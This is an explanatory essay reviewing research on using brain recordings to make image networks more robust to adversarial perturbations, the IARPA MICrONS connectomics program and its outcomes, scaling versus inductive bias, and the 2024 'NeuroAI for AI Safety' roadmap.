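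All seven networks resisted adversarial attacks better than networks trained with no brain data, with random targets, or with responses to the wrong pictures. Networks guided by V1 and V2 improved least, those guided by V4 improved more, and those guided by TO improved most. The order was the same under several other attacks and when the researchers reused the networks to write captions. This supports a 2019 prediction by Li and colleagues that areas beyond V1 would help more.

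Shao, Ren and colleagues (May 2026) asked in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* whether frequency preferences could explain these gains. An adversarial attack that can change a picture only slightly concentrates its changes at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive, so the frequencies of successful attacks indicate which it relies on. Networks that relied more on very coarse detail, below 3.5 cycles per picture, tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.98 for a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles, which earlier research had found to be critical for human object recognition.

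The researchers then tried to produce these preferences directly. They replaced 30 or 50 percent of the training photographs with versions that kept only a chosen band of frequencies intact. In the other bands, they scrambled the positions of the waves but not their strengths, which destroys the structure in those bands. They trained five ResNet18 networks per condition on 50 categories and attacked each network at seven strengths.

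Despite the correlation of 0.98, networks trained to rely on the middle band, or on both bands, were less robust than ordinary ones. A preference for low frequencies alone gave modest gains at best. In a comparison that more closely matched the training of the brain-guided networks, one low-frequency network shifted its preferences about twice as far as the guided networks had, and another up to four times as far. The first was no more robust than any of the seven guided networks, and the second only equaled the one guided by LO, an area between V4 and TO in the processing sequence. If a preference for low frequencies were the main cause of the guided networks' robustness, these larger shifts should have helped at least as much as guidance from TO.

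This is a good argument against the low-frequency explanation for the later visual areas, but not for V1. In the 2024 study, the network guided by LO was more robust than the one guided by V1, which was the area used in both early experiments. A low-frequency network that matches the LO-guided network is therefore probably at least as robust as one guided by V1. How the preference is induced may also matter. Li and colleagues built their blurring filter into the network, while Shao and colleagues changed only the training pictures. A built-in filter might work better, although it can also interfere with the calculations an attacker uses and make a network look more robust than it is.

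Shao and colleagues suggest that guidance works by changing how a network arranges pictures relative to one another, so that those of the same category lie close together and are easy to separate from the rest. They note that giving a network only coarse features of this arrangement qualitatively reproduced the benefit. If they are right, a simple rule might also replace the human recordings, as the pixel rule replaced the mouse recordings. The random and mismatched targets in the 2024 study cannot rule this out.

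### Are brain-like networks more robust in general?

Comparisons of existing networks have found only a loose connection between robustness and similarity to brains or people. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 networks and found that average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13 percent of the variation in adversarial robustness, although a few individual measures, including preference for shape over texture, predicted it well. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, measured how strongly activity in a brain or network favored one category over another for each picture, then compared these measurements. The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys but averaged 0.29 between monkeys and standard networks, and adversarial training did not increase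 it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures made to set it against another classifier, each of four leading robust classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing, while the majority choice of other people matched them at least 85 percent of the time. Seventeen robust classifiers not used to generate the pictures did better, averaging 67.3 percent, but people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Blurring may also bring networks closer to people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test pictures given to a large image model, without retraining it or using brain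 data. Its tendency to make mistakes on the same pictures as people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

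## Did the paper make a good case for the MICrONS program?

The Neuron article made a better case for recording the brain's activity than for mapping its wiring, although the wiring map distinguished MICrONS. By late 2026, the program had given neuroscientists a remarkable dataset, but the documented benefits for machine learning were modest and came from recordings of activity.

### What IARPA wanted

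IARPA wanted software that could interpret images as well as human analysts do. Its January 2015 call for proposals, issued more than four years before the Neuron article, contains much the same diagnosis. The text, as it appeared in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA is soliciting proposals for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) research*, describes the best algorithms of the time as brittle and poor at generalizing, whereas brains cope with heavy noise and can extrapolate from one example to a whole class.

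MICrONS started in 2016 as a five-year program. IARPA committed $100 million to reverse-engineering a cubic millimeter of brain and using the findings to improve algorithms, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. "Today's machine learning fails where humans excel," the program's head, Jacob Vogelstein, told Quanta Magazine (2016). An early program page, IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, lists three tasks that the new algorithms should eventually master: one-shot learning (recognizing a category after a single example), unsupervised clustering (sorting data into groups without labels) and scene parsing (working out which parts of a picture belong to which objects). As an example of one-shot learning, a later program manager, David Markowitz, explained in BrainFacts' *Teasing Out the Mysteries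 of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence* that somebody who has seen one Segway and heard its name will recognize the next one.

IARPA chose three teams: one led by David Cox at Harvard, one led by Tai Sing Lee at Carnegie Mellon, and one that combined Baylor, Princeton and the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Tolias took part in the third through NINAI (Neuroscience-Inspired Networks for Artificial Intelligence), a group he founded in 2016. A profile of him in MIT Technology Review described how the work passed from one institution to the next. His laboratory at Baylor recorded the activity of neurons in a cubic millimeter of a living mouse's cortex. The Allen Institute then sliced and photographed the brain, and the Princeton team used the photographs to trace which neurons connect. Researchers could then see both what a neuron responds to and which other neurons it connects to.

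### From wiring to activity

The profile, which came out before the Neuron article, emphasized structure. Tolias pointed out that a mouse's brain has roughly a hundred types of neuron, while a typical artificial network has two or three. The extra types include interneurons, which can stop large groups of other cells from firing. He also pointed out that brains have lateral connections between cells in the same layer and feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones, whereas signals in most artificial networks travel only forward. Tolias suspected that interneurons help brains generalize by regulating the lateral connections, and he hoped that networks with these features would learn from a single example.

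By the time of *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, the emphasis had moved to recorded activity. Sinz and colleagues still wanted to use the wiring maps, but they held that what the cells compute probably matters more than copied structure. There is good reason to think so, because a wiring diagram doesn't determine what cells compute. Suppose two cells each receive signals a and b, and one responds with 3a + b and the other with a + 3b. Their wiring diagrams are identical, but the first cell mostly follows a and the second mostly follows b. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, most maps of this kind show which cells connect but not how strongly, and in some cases the strengths appear to matter more than the connections. Synapse size gives some indication of strength, but the relationship varies a lot.

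This preference for function weakens the argument for the wiring map, the program's most distinctive product. Li and colleagues used recordings from living mice and needed no electron microscope, and neither did the later experiments with monkeys and people. If most of the useful bias is in the activity, IARPA could have obtained it without slicing, photographing and tracing brain tissue. The map may still help explain how a circuit produces its activity, and somebody might turn that explanation into a design rule for networks, as Zador hoped, but this is a slower and less certain way to improve algorithms.

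IARPA also promised more than the scientists did. Sinz and colleagues offered ideas about how neuroscience could guide the search for inductive biases. On its *MICrONS* page, IARPA describes algorithms expected to reach human-like performance from sparse data, and claims that a neurally informed algorithm outperformed the state of the art in mid-2019. It names neither the algorithm nor the test. The date would fit the mouse experiment by Li and colleagues, published that November, but in that experiment adversarial training protected against small pixel changes much better than the mouse data did. IARPA makes a narrower claim about the end of the program, that the teams delivered algorithms with improved robustness to noise. The page gives no result for one-shot learning, which Tolias and Markowitz had both presented as a main goal.

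### What the program delivered

The program's main papers appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presented the map. Four of the Neuron article's five authors took part, all except Bethge. According to a companion paper, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, the researchers recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons (cells that make other cells more likely to fire) in V1 and three other visual areas while one mouse watched natural videos. They then reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses from the same tissue. The recordings did not include the inhibitory interneurons that had interested Tolias.

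The foundation model is a large response model trained on many recordings at once, and an earlier version was trained on about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that this version needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to predict its cells' responses as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. It can also predict responses to kinds of pictures that were not in its training data. This matters for neural regularization and co-training, because Safarani and colleagues had to use a response model for pictures that their monkeys never saw.

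*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the map to show that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to be connected, even when they lie in different layers or areas. This is the sort of compact rule that Zador expected the genome to contain. However, the paper also found the same pattern in artificial networks with feedback connections, which had developed it just by learning a simple classification task. So the rule may well be useful, but engineers may not need data from mouse brains to get it.

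None of these papers reports a machine-learning system that works better because of the wiring map. Much of the help has instead gone from machine learning to neuroscience, since neural networks trace the cells in the photographs and predict how they respond. Research on fruit flies comes closer to the goal of MICrONS. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a network whose connections follow the wiring of the fly's visual system. Researchers trained the remaining parameters on a visual task, and the network's units came to behave like the corresponding cells in the fly. This shows that researchers can learn a lot about what cells do from a wiring map, but it did not produce a better image classifier.

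Extending the maps would be expensive. With 2024 methods, correcting the computer's tracing of a whole mouse brain would take an estimated 300,000 to one million years of human work. Scaling up the cost by brain volume gives $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human brain. A cheaper method would label each neuron with its own molecular barcode, so that a light microscope could tell neighboring cells apart. If this removed the need for human correction, a mouse map might cost about $7 million after an initial investment of $10 million.

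### Did larger networks win?

Sinz and colleagues expected more from inductive bias than from larger networks, but they were wrong about where the main progress would come from. The next generation of systems were large language models, which engineers improved largely by using more parameters, data and computation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) recounts that by late 2026 such systems had performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest and helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow.

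Architecture and training contributed to the success of these models, along with size. Most of them use the transformer, which has inductive biases of its own, and engineers also developed new ways of training. A defender of the prediction could count these as better biases, but they did not come from brain recordings, and they became powerful in networks far larger than those of 2019.

Only five months after the Neuron article, Hasson and colleagues had given a reason to expect this. They distinguish interpolation, which is predicting between known examples, from extrapolation, which is predicting beyond them. Suppose a learner has to predict y = x² and joins neighboring examples with straight lines. With examples from x = 0 to x = 1 in steps of 0.1, it predicts 0.305 for x = 0.55, close to the correct 0.3025. If it extends its last line to x = 3, it predicts 4.8, but the correct answer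 is 9. One remedy is to give the learner a better inductive bias, such as a preference for parabolas. Another is to collect examples up to x = 3, so that the same crude learner does well there too.

Hasson and colleagues argue that large networks take the second route and that brains probably do too. A cubic millimeter of cortex has about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or 300 million parameters, far more than a system limited to a few simple rules would need. One of their examples is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. It learned from 200 million pictures of eight million people and could then tell apart people it had never seen. They argue that the same network would be worse at recognizing East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones, and that would be because of the data, since the architecture would be the same.

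This is a strong objection to inferring better biases from better generalization, but learners still need some inductive bias. The line-joining learner, for example, has to assume that similar inputs have similar answers. With enough examples, though, such a general assumption can be good enough, and the specific biases that Sinz and colleagues wanted to take from brains become less important.

The disagreement is then about whether anyone can collect enough examples. Hasson and colleagues concede that their kind of learner does poorly outside the range of its data. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives the example of a self-driving car that reaches a broken traffic light just as a child runs into the street in a snowstorm. Ten such factors with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations. Large networks have done better than Sinz and colleagues expected, partly because the internet covers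 so many situations, but rare combinations remain a problem.

### Where perception still fails

The best models of 2026 also still make elementary mistakes in vision. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

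Stricter scoring could explain most of the fall to 85.8 percent, because a model that gets each answer right with a probability of 97 percent will get four independent answers right only 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly because a model's failure on them would be surprising. Still, two other tests point to the same weakness. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), researchers sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks, and attributed 53 percent to perception, such as misjudging size or which way something faces, 41 percent to a failure to infer what the picture did not show directly, and only 5 percent to logical reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on skills from reading text to tracking objects, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people.

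These results support the claim that brains see more reliably than networks do, but they are weaker evidence that brain data would make networks more reliable. Counting mugs has little to do with the noise and blur on which Li, Safarani and their colleagues tested brain data, and nobody in these studies tried to fix the networks' mistakes with brain recordings.

Adversarial examples have proved just as persistent. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They consider all the images that a network would confidently call a cat, including images that look like pure noise to people, and ask in how many independent directions this set extends. One of their measures is:

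d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the images in one direction. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, d = 3²/3 = 3. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variation lies in one direction.

A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a set of such pictures can have up to 3,072 dimensions. The set of images that an ordinary classifier assigned to one category had about 3,060 dimensions, while the set of real photographs of one category had about 10. A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every point, so a picture of a dog almost always has an image nearby that the network would call a cat. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 when the set has few dimensions to about 50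 when it fills the space. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, which fits this explanation, but even the most robust network's sets had far more dimensions than the sets of real photographs.

CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned images, still had the problem. The set of images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and the set for a caption of random letters had about as many. CLIP dates from 2021, so newer models might do better. The comparison with people is also uneven. It sets every image a network would accept as a cat against ordinary photographs of cats, but people would also accept many other images, including drawings and slightly noisy photographs. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that dense data alone will produce human-like perception.

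The 2019 prediction about size has held up best for robustness. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the most robust classifiers of small images took about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, and were still less robust than people. Reaching human-level robustness on ImageNet by the same methods would take several orders of magnitude more computation than training GPT-4.

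### Brain data as a route to safer AI

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap from 2024, proposes using brain data to make AI safer without making it much more capable, whereas IARPA wanted more capable algorithms. Its rationale is that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without destroying themselves and cooperate. Its eight proposals include modeling how the senses respond, simulating brains in detail, fine-tuning AI on brain data, and using neuroscience methods to examine what happens inside artificial networks. Of the roadmap's 15 authors, who include Zador, only Tolias also co-wrote the Neuron article.

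In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues are cautious about the method that Li and colleagues tested. In the roadmap's simulation, adding similarity matching to adversarial training improved accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. This gain is useful, because achieving it otherwise might require about twice as much computation, but Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow". They have more hope that understanding how brains form robust representations will inspire new algorithms.

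They also judge some of the most promising proposals infeasible for now, because researchers lack the necessary data and tools. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and about every 1.6 years with imaging. The computation used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months, so it grows by a factor of at least 75 in 5.2 years. Simulating the whole human brain would require a map of its wiring, and even a complete map would not show the strengths of the connections or the rules by which they change. The roadmap recommends coordinated projects over the next seven years to build better recording devices, collect large recordings during natural behavior, and simulate the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons. It leaves one approach, using brain data to make networks more robust, to ordinary academic research.
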